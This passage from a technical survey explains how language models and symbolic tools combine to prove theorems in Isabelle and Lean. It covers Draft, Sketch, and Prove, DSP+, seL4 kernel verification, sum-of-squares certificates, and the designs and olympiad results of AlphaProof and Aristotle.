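Isabelle users often list intermediate claims and then call Sledgehammer to prove each one. Draft, Sketch, and Prove automates this. A person or a language model first drafts a proof in ordinary language. A second model, OpenAI's Codex in the original experiments, receives a few worked examples and turns the draft into a formal sketch with gaps. For each gap, the system tries eleven standard tactics, then Sledgehammer. If any gap stays open, the system tries another sketch, up to 100 per problem.

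One of the paper's problems is to prove that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes the square. The original sketch is in Isabelle and has more steps, but a shorter version in Lean needs only two gaps:

```
theorem example_ineq (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1 := by
  have h1 : 28 * a^2 - 10 * a + 25/28 = 28 * (a - 5/28)^2 := by
    sorry
  have h2 : 0 ≤ 28 * (a - 5/28)^2 := by
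    sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` states an intermediate result. The last line already proves the theorem from h1 and h2, because together they give 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28, and 25/28 is less than 1. The tactic `ring` fills the first gap, since both sides of h1 are the same polynomial. The tactic `positivity` fills the second, since squares are never negative. The one idea in the proof is the number 5/28, which comes from the draft. If the model had written 5/14 instead, h1 would be false and no prover could fill that gap.

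These were the results on miniF2F's test problems in Isabelle:

| Method | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| Sledgehammer | 10.4% |
| Sledgehammer and eleven tactics | 20.9% |
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove, human drafts | 39.3% |
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove, drafts by Google's Minerva | 38.9% |
| The same with no draft | 34.0% |
| Human drafts, but the model writes complete proofs without gaps | 30.3% |

The scores are now of historical interest, but the comparisons show why the method worked. Removing the automated provers lowered the score by nine points, more than removing the draft did. Drafts by the largest Minerva model were almost as useful as human ones.

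An incorrect draft could still lead to a formal proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to formal proofs and found that 21 were wrong. In 13 of the 21, the automated provers had found the proof more or less without the draft. In the other eight, the model that wrote the sketch had skipped or corrected the bad step.

A correct draft can also fail because of its notation. The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The human solution wrote (x, y) for the greatest common divisor of x and y. The sketch copied the notation, which in Isabelle means an ordered pair, and so contained the false claim that (21n + 4, 14n + 3) equals (7n + 1, 14n + 3). Minerva's draft wrote out the divisions in full:

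21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + 7n + 1
14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1

The system turned both lines into intermediate claims and completed the proof.

### DSP+: the same method with newer models

Draft, Sketch, and Prove did not transfer well to Lean. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that two attempts to rebuild it in Lean reached at most 28% and 31% on miniF2F, despite using newer models. Cao and colleagues blame Aesop, Lean's general search tactic, which is weaker than Sledgehammer. By then, most groups had turned to training models that write complete Lean proofs or choose tactics. Cao and colleagues instead built their system, DSP+, by combining existing models, without training any of their own.

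In DSP+, the draft now comes from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DSP+ discards the working and keeps a short list of the main steps. The sketching model, DeepSeek-V3, must then list the hypotheses each gap needs, because both the models and the symbolic search do worse when the goal includes irrelevant ones.

DSP+ also tries to save faulty sketches. If Lean can't parse an intermediate claim, the program comments out that line and everything that depends on it. If the error is in the proof of a claim, the program keeps the claim and replaces the faulty part of the proof with `sorry`. This often leaves a usable outline, so the sketching model doesn't have to start again.

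Aesop fills the gaps by searching through a tree of tactics. Some tactics come from its own rules, and others come from BFS-Prover, a seven-billion-parameter language model that proposes the next tactic. Other researchers had already trained BFS-Prover on Lean proofs, so "without training" means only that the DSP+ team did no further training.

DSP+ solved 52.5% of miniF2F's test problems with one attempt, 74.2% with 128 and 79.5% with 1,024. When the larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts, it solved 80.7% with 1,024 attempts, matching Kimina-Prover, a specially trained model with 72 billion parameters, while using fewer tokens in total. Combining several configurations raised the score to 83.6%, below the 88.9% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs. DSP+ was also the first system to prove Problem 1 of the 2019 IMO. On PutnamBench, it solved only 24 of 644 problems.

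When only Aesop and common tactics filled the gaps, without the step-by-step model, the score at 128 attempts fell from 74.2% to 47.5%. Removing the hypothesis hints or the repair of faulty lines also lowered the score. The draft mattered less because DeepSeek-V3 could write a good sketch directly from the problem. Asking for short drafts slightly lowered the score when the system had many attempts. Human solutions, which had given the best test result in 2022, now made the system worse.

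### Verifying an operating system kernel

Software verification is a harder test of the gap-filling tools than contest problems are. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its Isabelle proof runs to more than 100,000 lines, took roughly 20 person-years, and uses tactics and lemmas written for the project. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one seL4 theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the leading models of late 2025. Both misused the project's main tactic and cited lemmas that do not exist, and several rounds of Isabelle's error messages did not help.

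The system they presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026 uses much smaller models, with 1.7 or 7 billion parameters. The team trained them on 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step a person took there. At each state the search explores, the model generates 128 candidate steps. The search then ranks the resulting states by GPT-f's score (the sum of the steps' log-probabilities) divided by the number of steps so far. Without the division, the score favours short proofs, since every added step lowers the sum.

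When Isabelle rejects a step, the program tries to repair it. If the tactic doesn't apply, the program tries the cited facts with the twelve most common tactics. If a cited fact doesn't exist, the program replaces it with real facts that have similar names, chosen from 128 that MePo selects as relevant. These repairs were enough to prove almost a quarter of 77 difficult theorems for which the model had not produced a single valid first step.

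Two other Isabelle tools look for states that aren't worth exploring. QuickCheck tests a goal on random values, and Nitpick searches for small counterexamples. A third tool finds states equivalent to earlier ones. For a theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Duplicates made up 44.2%, and counterexamples ruled out 52.3% of the rest, leaving about a quarter. This filtering saves time, but it did not directly raise the share of theorems proved.

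Sledgehammer is too slow to run at every step, so the program uses it only if the search fails, on the 16 most promising proof states. In one example, the goal was to prove that a relation between access rights is symmetric. The model split the proof by the type of one of the rights, and Sledgehammer then proved the remaining cases one by one.

The larger model's version proved 2,167 theorems, or 77.6% of those in the evaluation, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone and 7.8% for the best earlier system based on a language model. It proved 69.8% of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were not in the training data. It did worse on long proofs, proving about a fifth of the 393 theorems whose human proofs have more than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs.

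He and colleagues also built the system up piece by piece around an ordinary model, DeepSeek v3.2, on a sample of 200 theorems:

| Configuration | Proved |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek alone | 5.5% |
| with tree search | 12.5% |
| with tree search and retrieved facts and steps | 33.0% |
| with all of these and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Small trained model, tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Sledgehammer raised the success rate of a general model that already had the relevant facts by 19 percentage points. Training had a larger effect, raising the seven-billion-parameter model's success rate without Sledgehammer from 0% to 59.8%.

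### Inequalities: guessing a certificate and making it exact

The work of proving an inequality divides naturally between a language model and a symbolic program. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, sort the usual proof steps into scaling and rewriting. Scaling replaces an expression with a bound from a known inequality, which a symbolic program can do. Rewriting puts the inequality into an equivalent form, and because there are endless ways to do this, the language model chooses among them. A valid bound can still be too weak and leave a false goal, so the system also has to discard bad goals and rank the others. The system set a new best result on 161 competition inequalities without extra training data.

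Another approach asks the model for a certificate, an object that is hard to find but makes the proof easy to check. To show that a polynomial f is never negative, it is enough to write it as a sum of squares. This is possible exactly when there is a symmetric matrix G such that

f(x) = v(x)ᵀ G v(x)

where v(x) is a list of monomials (products of the variables, such as x₁x₂) and G is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀGu is never negative for any vector u. For the earlier inequality, f(a) = 28a² − 10a + 1 and v(a) = (1, a). The rows of G are (1, −5) and (−5, 28), and the certificate is

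28a² − 10a + 1 = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28

This is easy with one variable, but a polynomial of degree four in ten variables can need a matrix with 66 rows and 2,211 independent entries.

*From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (Zuo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces NSPI, a system in which a language model guesses an approximate sum of squares. In the example, the model might write 0.1786 for 5/28. Lean would reject the identity because the middle term would be −10.0016a. NSPI therefore refines the numbers with Newton's method, converts them into exact fractions, and inserts the result into a ready-made Lean proof.

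Training data is easy to make because a program can choose a suitable matrix first and multiply it out, and the team generated more than a million examples this way. In the later reinforcement learning, the reward for accuracy was 1/(1 + α·e), where e is the distance between the guessed polynomial and the true one and α is a constant. This formula gives some reward for near misses because the symbolic stage can correct them, whereas under a reward based on Lean's kernel they would count as failures. On 522 problems with up to ten variables, NSPI outperformed both purely symbolic methods and other systems that use language models. NSPI cannot prove every true inequality of this kind, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

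### What automated provers still add

Contest problems no longer require a separate automated prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 beat DSP+ on miniF2F by writing complete proofs, and DSP+ itself needed a language model to help fill the gaps in its sketches. Complete proofs written by a model can still use symbolic search, because the model can call `linarith` or `nlinarith` at any step. Aristotle and LEAP still break a theorem into lemmas, as a sketch does, but they rely on language models to prove them.

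Automated provers can still finish routine goals in a large library with little computation. In October 2026, Bodingbauer and Kovács tested their hammer, which connects Lean to Vampire, on 196,083 Mathlib theorems. With ten seconds for each, it proved 96,289, or 49%. The five other Lean tools in the comparison all failed on 21,158 of these. The hammer received the facts used in each original proof, so the experiment did not test whether it could find them in the library. The comparison included no language models.

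Some of the goals it can prove are not obvious to a person. Suppose that in some group the square of every element commutes with everything. Then so does every product of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹. The written proof depends on spotting that this product is itself made of squares:

aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = a² · (a⁻¹b)² · (b⁻¹)²

Vampire proves the theorem in a single call, with no hint.

A hammer, which passes goals to automated provers, is much less useful when the proof still needs a plan. Sledgehammer could not finish any of the 241 seL4 validation theorems on which the search had failed. He et al. suggest that a frontier model might plan such proofs while small models propose the individual steps.

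Counterexample tools can also reveal that a goal was never provable. In 23 of those 241 failures, QuickCheck found a genuine counterexample during the search. The benchmark's makers had probably dropped an assumption when they extracted the theorem from the original seL4 files. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found eight wrongly formalized problems in miniF2F by looking at the gaps that DSP+ could not fill.

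## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning inside Lean

Like GPT-f, AlphaProof searches for a proof one tactic at a time, with a neural network suggesting the tactics. It works entirely inside Lean, without a hammer or a proof sketch. It differs from GPT-f mainly in how it learned. Google DeepMind had it attempt millions of formal problems and kept retraining the network on the proofs that Lean accepted. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of that year's six IMO problems, including the hardest.

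DeepMind trained AlphaProof with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It had already used this method for AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

### Tactics as moves

Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a one-player game. The state is Lean's proof state, which the network reads as text, and each action is a tactic, also written as text. Lean runs the tactic and computes the next state. The attempt ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

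AlphaProof assigns each tactic a reward of −1. The return of a state is the sum of the rewards from that state to the end of the proof, so a goal that takes four more tactics has a return of −4, and the shortest proof has the highest return.

This needs an extra rule when a tactic splits a goal, as when Lean replaces the goal p ∧ q with the separate goals p and q. The natural choice would be to add up the returns of the parts. AlphaProof takes their minimum instead, so only the longest part counts. Suppose a tactic leaves two subgoals that need 3 and 5 further tactics:

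minimum rule: −1 + min(−3, −5) = −6

sum rule: −1 + (−3) + (−5) = −9

The sum rule counts all nine tactics in the proof, while the minimum rule counts only the six on its longest branch. If the first tactic instead split the goal into subgoals needing four tactics each, or one and seven, the sum rule would give −9 in both cases. The minimum rule would give −5 for the even split and −8 for the uneven one, so it encourages the network to divide a goal into parts of similar difficulty. It can also score a longer proof higher than a shorter one. A nine-tactic proof with subgoals of three and five tactics scores −6, while a seven-tactic proof with no split scores −7.

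The reward takes no account of how much work each tactic does. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1

whenever a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. AlphaProof needed two tactics. One cites the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The other calls `nlinarith` with facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a, and Lean's own automation does the rest. The return is −2.

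A tactic counts as valid only if it runs without error, leaves no `sorry` and produces a proof term of the right type. When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the program copies the proof state once for each subgoal and closes the other goals in that copy with a private placeholder, so the search can treat the subgoals as independent problems. Once every subgoal has a proof, the program writes the original statement and the complete proof to a file and runs ordinary Lean on it. It also checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which ensures that no placeholder remains.

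### The network and the AND–OR tree

The network has 3 billion parameters and two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy lists tactics to try, each with a probability. The value estimates the return, which amounts to predicting how many tactics the longest remaining branch of the proof will take.

The search stores what it has tried in an AND–OR tree. At an ordinary (OR) node, only one tactic has to lead to a proof. When a tactic splits the goal into subgoals, the program adds an AND node, whose subgoals all need proofs.

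Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts from the theorem and moves down the tree. At an ordinary node s, it follows the tactic a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already followed a from s, and the sum runs over all the tactics b tried there. The second term therefore favours tactics that the search has neglected. π(a | s) is the policy's probability for the tactic, c(s) controls how much the search explores, and τ is a constant. Q converts the estimated number of tactics left, n, into a number between 0 and 1:

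Q = 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

A tactic that should finish the proof immediately has a Q of 1. Q is about 0.95 with six tactics to go and about 0.61 with 50.

Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which makes the probabilities count almost equally in the formula. If the policy gives one tactic a thousand times the probability of another, the first tactic's weight is only about 3.5% higher. The policy therefore influences the search mostly through which tactics it generates.

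When the search reaches an unexplored state, the program uses the policy to generate six tactics and tests them in Lean. It discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then uses the network's estimate for the new state to update every node on the path back up the tree. If the search keeps returning to one state, the program generates more tactics there. Under the published settings, the first extra batch comes after roughly 2,150 visits.

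At an AND node, the search passes up the minimum value of the subgoals, which matches the definition of the return. On the way down, the formula uses 1 − Q in place of Q, which directs the search to the hardest subgoal that still lacks a proof. The split is useless if that subgoal has no proof. In the earlier example, 1 − Q is about 0.02 for the subgoal that needs three tactics and 0.04 for the one that needs five, so the search prefers the second.

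Unlike a chess program, which has to choose a move before its opponent replies, AlphaProof never has to commit to a tactic. It therefore keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier state.

### From one million problems to 80 million

A prover needs a different theorem for each training attempt, and people had formalized far too few, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean.

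Experts first translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini wrote more explanations modelled on these, which gave about 7,000 training examples. The translation model then translated problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove each new statement equivalent to the trusted one. Adding the translations that passed this check expanded the training data to about 70,000 examples.

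The finished translator turned roughly one million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Each problem yielded many statements because the team generated several translations of it and repeated the process whenever the translator improved. If a problem asked for an answer, as in "find all n", the translator received plausible answers to put into the statement.

On a test of 50 IMO problems, 60% of AlphaProof's translations into Lean were correct on the first attempt, with 81.3% correct in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and only 33.3% in combinatorics. Many of the 80 million translated statements must therefore differ in meaning from the original problems.

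Such statements are still useful for training, because AlphaProof can try to disprove them as well as prove them. For example, n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, but if the translation leaves out "odd", the statement becomes false, since n = 2 gives 3. AlphaProof can then prove the negation by proposing n = 2 and having Lean check the arithmetic. Lean checks this disproof as strictly as any proof, so the network gets a sound example of how to refute a claim.

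A bad translation can still waste effort by turning a hard problem into a trivial one. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof often settled mistranslated problems quickly, and that some of them were interesting in their own right.

### Proving and disproving

Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, with all Lean code removed. It then learned to imitate human-written tactics from about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics in Mathlib.

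In the main stage, a scheduling program called the matchmaker assigns the problems. Nobody knows in advance which of the 80 million statements are true, so the matchmaker chooses at random, with equal odds, whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove each one. For a disproof, the program replaces the goal with the negation of the complete statement, so the same network and search can handle both tasks.

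The matchmaker favors problems at the limit of the network's current ability. New problems and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time get a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.1 if a problem is still unsolved after eight attempts and to 0.001 after twelve proofs in a row. The matchmaker doesn't select disproved statements again. The budget for each attempt starts at 250 simulations and rises by 17% for each recent failure on that problem, up to 16,000.

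The network learns from completed proofs and disproofs, mixed with some of the original Mathlib data. It does not learn from failed attempts, because its value function predicts the length of a proof and a failed attempt has no proof to measure. GPT-f's value function also learned from failed goals.

Training on Mathlib took about ten TPU days, where a TPU day is one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days, and the main stage took about 80,000, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. As training progressed, the network needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably out of reach for most academic groups.

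Disproving statements also helps find errors in formal problems. DeepMind's team corrected several statements in miniF2F and PutnamBench during the project, including some in miniF2F that were false or had contradictory hypotheses. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures written in Lean, plan to run AlphaProof on it from time to time to help find wrong formalizations.

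### Test-time reinforcement learning

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can go on training, this time for one particular problem. The team calls this test-time reinforcement learning.

Gemini first writes variants of the target problem in Lean, guided by a collection of 791 examples. A variant may simplify the problem, generalize it, state a possible lemma, carry over an idea from a similar problem or isolate one step of a proof. If the problem asks about all functions with some property, for instance, a variant might assume that the function is linear. Another program systematically changes the hypotheses and the goal. The most promising variants become starting points for more, and after up to 15 rounds there are hundreds of thousands of different statements for a single target.

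A copy of the trained network then goes through the same cycle of attempts and retraining, but only on the target and its variants. It tries to prove or disprove them, learns from every success, and keeps retrying the target. Training stops once it proves the target.

Hubert and colleagues compare the method to the mathematician George Pólya's advice that students stuck on a problem try a related one. Working on the variants changes the network so that it suggests better tactics and evaluates states of this kind more accurately. The final proof doesn't have to cite any of the variants as lemmas. As with mistranslated problems, a false variant can be as useful as a true one.

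### What more computing bought

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on a corrected version of miniF2F, on 189 PutnamBench problems from even-numbered years, and on formal-imo, a new collection of 258 past IMO problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. These are the shares it solved at different average budgets per problem:

| Method and budget | miniF2F test | formal-imo | PutnamBench test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
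| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest compute budget is 360,000 times the smallest and adds 25 percentage points on formal-imo. Using it on all 258 problems takes 129,000 TPU days, more than the main stage of training.

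Hubert and colleagues argue that test-time training finds proofs that more search alone would not. The table supports this only in part, because it has no result for plain search at 50 TPU days. On formal-imo, a tenfold increase in compute adds about four points with search and between four and five with test-time training. Scores did keep rising with test-time training at budgets with no published search results.

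The formal-imo scores are also somewhat generous because, as in miniF2F, the formal statements in Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* include the answer.

Combinatorics was by far the weakest subject. Between the smallest and largest compute budgets, AlphaProof's score rose from 44.8% to 72.6% in algebra and from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics. Poor translation may be part of the reason, because if only a third of the combinatorics problems were translated faithfully, the network had less practice on real ones. The experiments don't separate this effect from the difficulty of the subject.

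These were the best results when the paper came out in November 2025. AlphaProof had solved 56.1% of the Putnam problems, compared with 5.3% of the same problems for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The perfect PutnamBench scores came in 2026.

### The 2024 olympiad

The team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings before the IMO released its problems in July 2024. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem. The judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had advised that the main question was whether the system could solve formally stated problems rather than translate them. In a side experiment, the automatic translator translated Problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly.

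Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and the experts left the answer blank in the Lean statement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate.

Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. A wrong answer such as "all integers" is easy to refute, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong candidate answers for this problem and 98% for Problem 2.

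For Problem 6 it eliminated only 7%. This problem concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the smallest c such that, for every function of this kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. Refuting the candidate 3 requires proving that there are never more than two values, which is the main difficulty of the problem. The quick filter therefore left most of the wrong answers in place.

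With the answers filled in, AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of test-time training. The judges gave all three proofs full marks. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. Together with AlphaGeometry2's solution to Problem 4, the proofs earned 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. Gold started at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants reached it, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

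The contestants had nine hours in total. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked, half in jest, whether a system that needed three days for one problem could claim a silver medal. Gowers made the same point in Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024), saying that people with so much time would certainly have scored higher, though he added that the result was still well beyond earlier automatic provers. The comparison with medallists is therefore a fair measure of which problems the system could solve, but not of its speed.

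### Two proofs and two failures

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive integers a, b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same number g for all large n. The only such pair is (1, 1). The key is the number m = ab + 1. Since m shares no prime factor with a or b, Euler's theorem gives a positive integer k such that aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1 when divided by m.

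If n is large and one less than a multiple of k, then a · aⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by m, so a(aⁿ + b) leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is 0. Hence m divides aⁿ + b. By the same argument, m divides bⁿ + a, so it also divides g. If n is instead a large multiple of k, then aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. Since m divides g and g divides aⁿ + b, m must divide 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a = 1. Exchanging a and b gives b = 1.

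AlphaProof found essentially this argument, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay on the system's 2024 solutions. It took the steps in an unusual order, first proving that a = b = 1 if m divides g, and then proving that m divides g.

The Lean code is much stranger than the mathematics. In Wieser's (2024) thread on Lean's chat forum, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn pointed out that the proof begins with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. In the same thread, Kim Morrison saw this as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. The search also stops at the first proof it finds, without going back to remove pointless steps.

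For Problem 6, a complete solution needs an example in which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values and a proof that it never takes more. One such example is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which the sum is 0 if r is an integer and −2 otherwise. To prove the upper bound, a person would usually start by proving general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice and that f(0) = 0. Setting y = −f(x) then gives f(−f(x)) = −x under either equation. It follows that f has an inverse and that f(r) + f(−r) equals f(r) − f⁻¹(r), which is easier to study.

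AlphaProof instead applied the two equations repeatedly to particular values and worked through a long series of cases. *AlphaProof and the IMO* calls this solution a grind and finds no general result about f in it. The solution is as good as any other proof as evidence that the statement is true, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know why there are at most two values.

Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. In Problem 5, a snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns that contains hidden monsters, and it returns to the start whenever it meets one. The problem asks how many attempts the snail needs to guarantee a crossing. Stating this in Lean requires defining a strategy as a function from everything the snail has learned so far to its next path, and then defining what it means for a strategy to succeed against every arrangement of monsters. The experts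 had not managed this by the end of the first day. *AlphaProof and the IMO* suggested that the list of guesses might have lacked the right answer, but Hubert and colleagues later confirmed that the answer was on the list and the system had failed to prove it.

Problem 3 is about a sequence in which, after an arbitrary start, each term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Known solutions require inventing a way to track the sequence, usually a diagram. The team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result worth one point and let it run for another day, without success.

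AlphaProof can fail on a problem that it proved in an earlier run. The benchmark results published in 2025 list Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved, although the contest version of AlphaProof had proved it. In the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a reader asked about this discrepancy, and Timothy Chow reported that one of the paper's Putnam proofs no longer ran because Lean's developers had changed `field_simp`, a tactic the proof uses to simplify fractions. The proof still works in the version of Lean that AlphaProof wrote it for, but anyone who wants to keep such a proof in a growing library has to repair it, and code like AlphaProof's is hard to repair by hand.

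The silver-medal score remained the best by an AI system for only a year. Scientific American reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, just enough for gold.

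## Aristotle: proof search and generated lemmas at the 2025 olympiad

AlphaProof worked out its proofs tactic by tactic inside Lean. Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, adds a plan in ordinary language. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three parts: a search program that fills the gaps in a Lean file, a pipeline of prompts that writes lemmas for the search to prove, and a geometry engine called Yuclid that works outside Lean. Together they solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO.

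### Searching a graph of proof states

The search takes Lean code and tries to replace every `sorry` in it with a proof. As in AlphaProof, a single network suggests steps and estimates how promising each state is, and the search uses the same AND–OR logic.

Before each step, Aristotle's model generates hidden reasoning of varying length, then one or more tactics with comments in English. The hidden reasoning is gone by the next step, but the comments stay in the proof, so the model can still read what it was attempting. The team had to enforce the comments early in training, but later the reward for successful proofs was enough to keep the model writing them. The prompt also lists the steps that led to the current state. The team found that this list made the model go in circles less often, although the state alone is in principle enough to continue.

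Different sequences of proof steps often lead to the same state. For example, a proof that has to simplify two hypotheses can start with either one. In a tree, the two orders end in separate nodes, and the search may do all the later work twice. Aristotle merges states that have the same goals, hypotheses and variable names, which turns the tree into a graph.

Aristotle also merges steps that lead to the same states. It samples many steps and counts how often each distinct result occurs, so different wordings of the same step are counted together. GPT-f instead ranked a step by the probability of its text, which is misleading when the same step can be written in many ways. If one step has six possible wordings with a probability of 10% each, and a rival has a single wording with 40%, GPT-f ranks each of the six below the rival, although their combined probability is 60%.

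The program chooses where to search next by comparing the range of plausible values for each step. A step's range is wide if the program has hardly tried it. The program follows the step whose range has the highest upper bound. If that step leaves several goals, the program starts with the hardest, as AlphaProof does. It treats the goal whose range has the lowest lower bound as the hardest.

A proof attempt can produce a false goal even when the theorem is true. For example, a model that needs to prove a² > a for an integer a ≥ 2 might try to prove it for every integer a, which fails at a = 1. AlphaProof chose at the start of an attempt whether to prove or disprove the complete statement, whereas Aristotle can try to prove a goal's negation at any state that has a single goal. Once it proves the negation, it stops working on that state.

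Disproofs are also useful outside a search. Achim and colleagues ran Aristotle on several chapters of a Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, and it found four false exercises. According to one of them, f has derivative L at x₀ exactly when, for every ε > 0, all x close enough to x₀ satisfy

|f(x) − f(x₀) − L(x − x₀)| < ε|x − x₀|

At x = x₀ both sides are 0, and 0 < 0 is false, so no function on the real line meets the condition. Aristotle gave the constant function 0 as a counterexample. The exercise would have been correct with ≤ in place of <.

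### Writing lemmas and revising the list

For harder theorems, a language model first writes a proof in ordinary language, then reorganizes it into a sequence of lemmas that build on one another and have very short proofs. The model translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects any errors Lean reports. The search then attempts the lemmas before the target theorem, and later proofs can cite any lemma already proved.

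This resembles Draft, Sketch, and Prove, but it tolerates more mistakes. A sketch derives the theorem from particular intermediate claims, so one false claim can make it fail. If one of Aristotle's lemmas is false or badly translated, the search can leave it unproved and try to prove the theorem using the others. A mistranslated lemma also can't make the final result wrong, because Lean checks the whole proof against the target statement, which is the only statement that needs a faithful translation.

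If the target is still unproved at the end of a round, the program marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the model for a new list. The model keeps the proved lemmas and adds others. The program also prompts it to consider whether the attempt failed because the plan is unworkable or because the plan is sound but its steps are too large for the search.

On Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, Aristotle turned a flawed draft into a correct proof. In an infinite sequence of positive integers, each term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous one, and the task is to find every possible first term. In one draft, Aristotle showed that a certain term was smaller than the one before and concluded that the sequence was strictly decreasing from then on, and therefore eventually constant. The first step fails because one decrease doesn't guarantee another, and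 the second fails because a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant. During formalization, Aristotle repaired the argument but kept its sound underlying idea, that positive integers can't keep decreasing forever. The comments in the finished Lean file follow the corrected argument, so they explain the proof better than the draft did.

### Retraining during a run

Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can keep learning while it works on one problem. It attempts the problem and the lemmas from the pipeline several times. If the problem remains unsolved, Aristotle retrains the model on records of those searches and starts again.

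Aristotle trains on lemmas from its proof outlines, which it has to prove anyway, whereas AlphaProof needed hundreds of thousands of invented variants of a problem. A method Aristotle learns on a lemma from one outline can then help with a lemma from another. Achim and colleagues found this especially useful when a problem involves new definitions for which Lean has only basic facts. At first the model has to assemble long chains of elementary commands, but after retraining it produces them more readily.

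Retraining before the olympiad let Aristotle solve difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. Achim and colleagues give no figures for this improvement, so it is hard to say how much of the 2025 result depended on retraining.

In ordinary training before a run, AlphaProof learned its value estimates only from completed proofs, whereas Aristotle also learned them from nearby states that it had disproved or had failed to prove after considerable effort. The team also trained Aristotle's model on proofs of intermediate goals, presented as proofs of separate theorems, which gave it more examples from each successful search.

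### Yuclid

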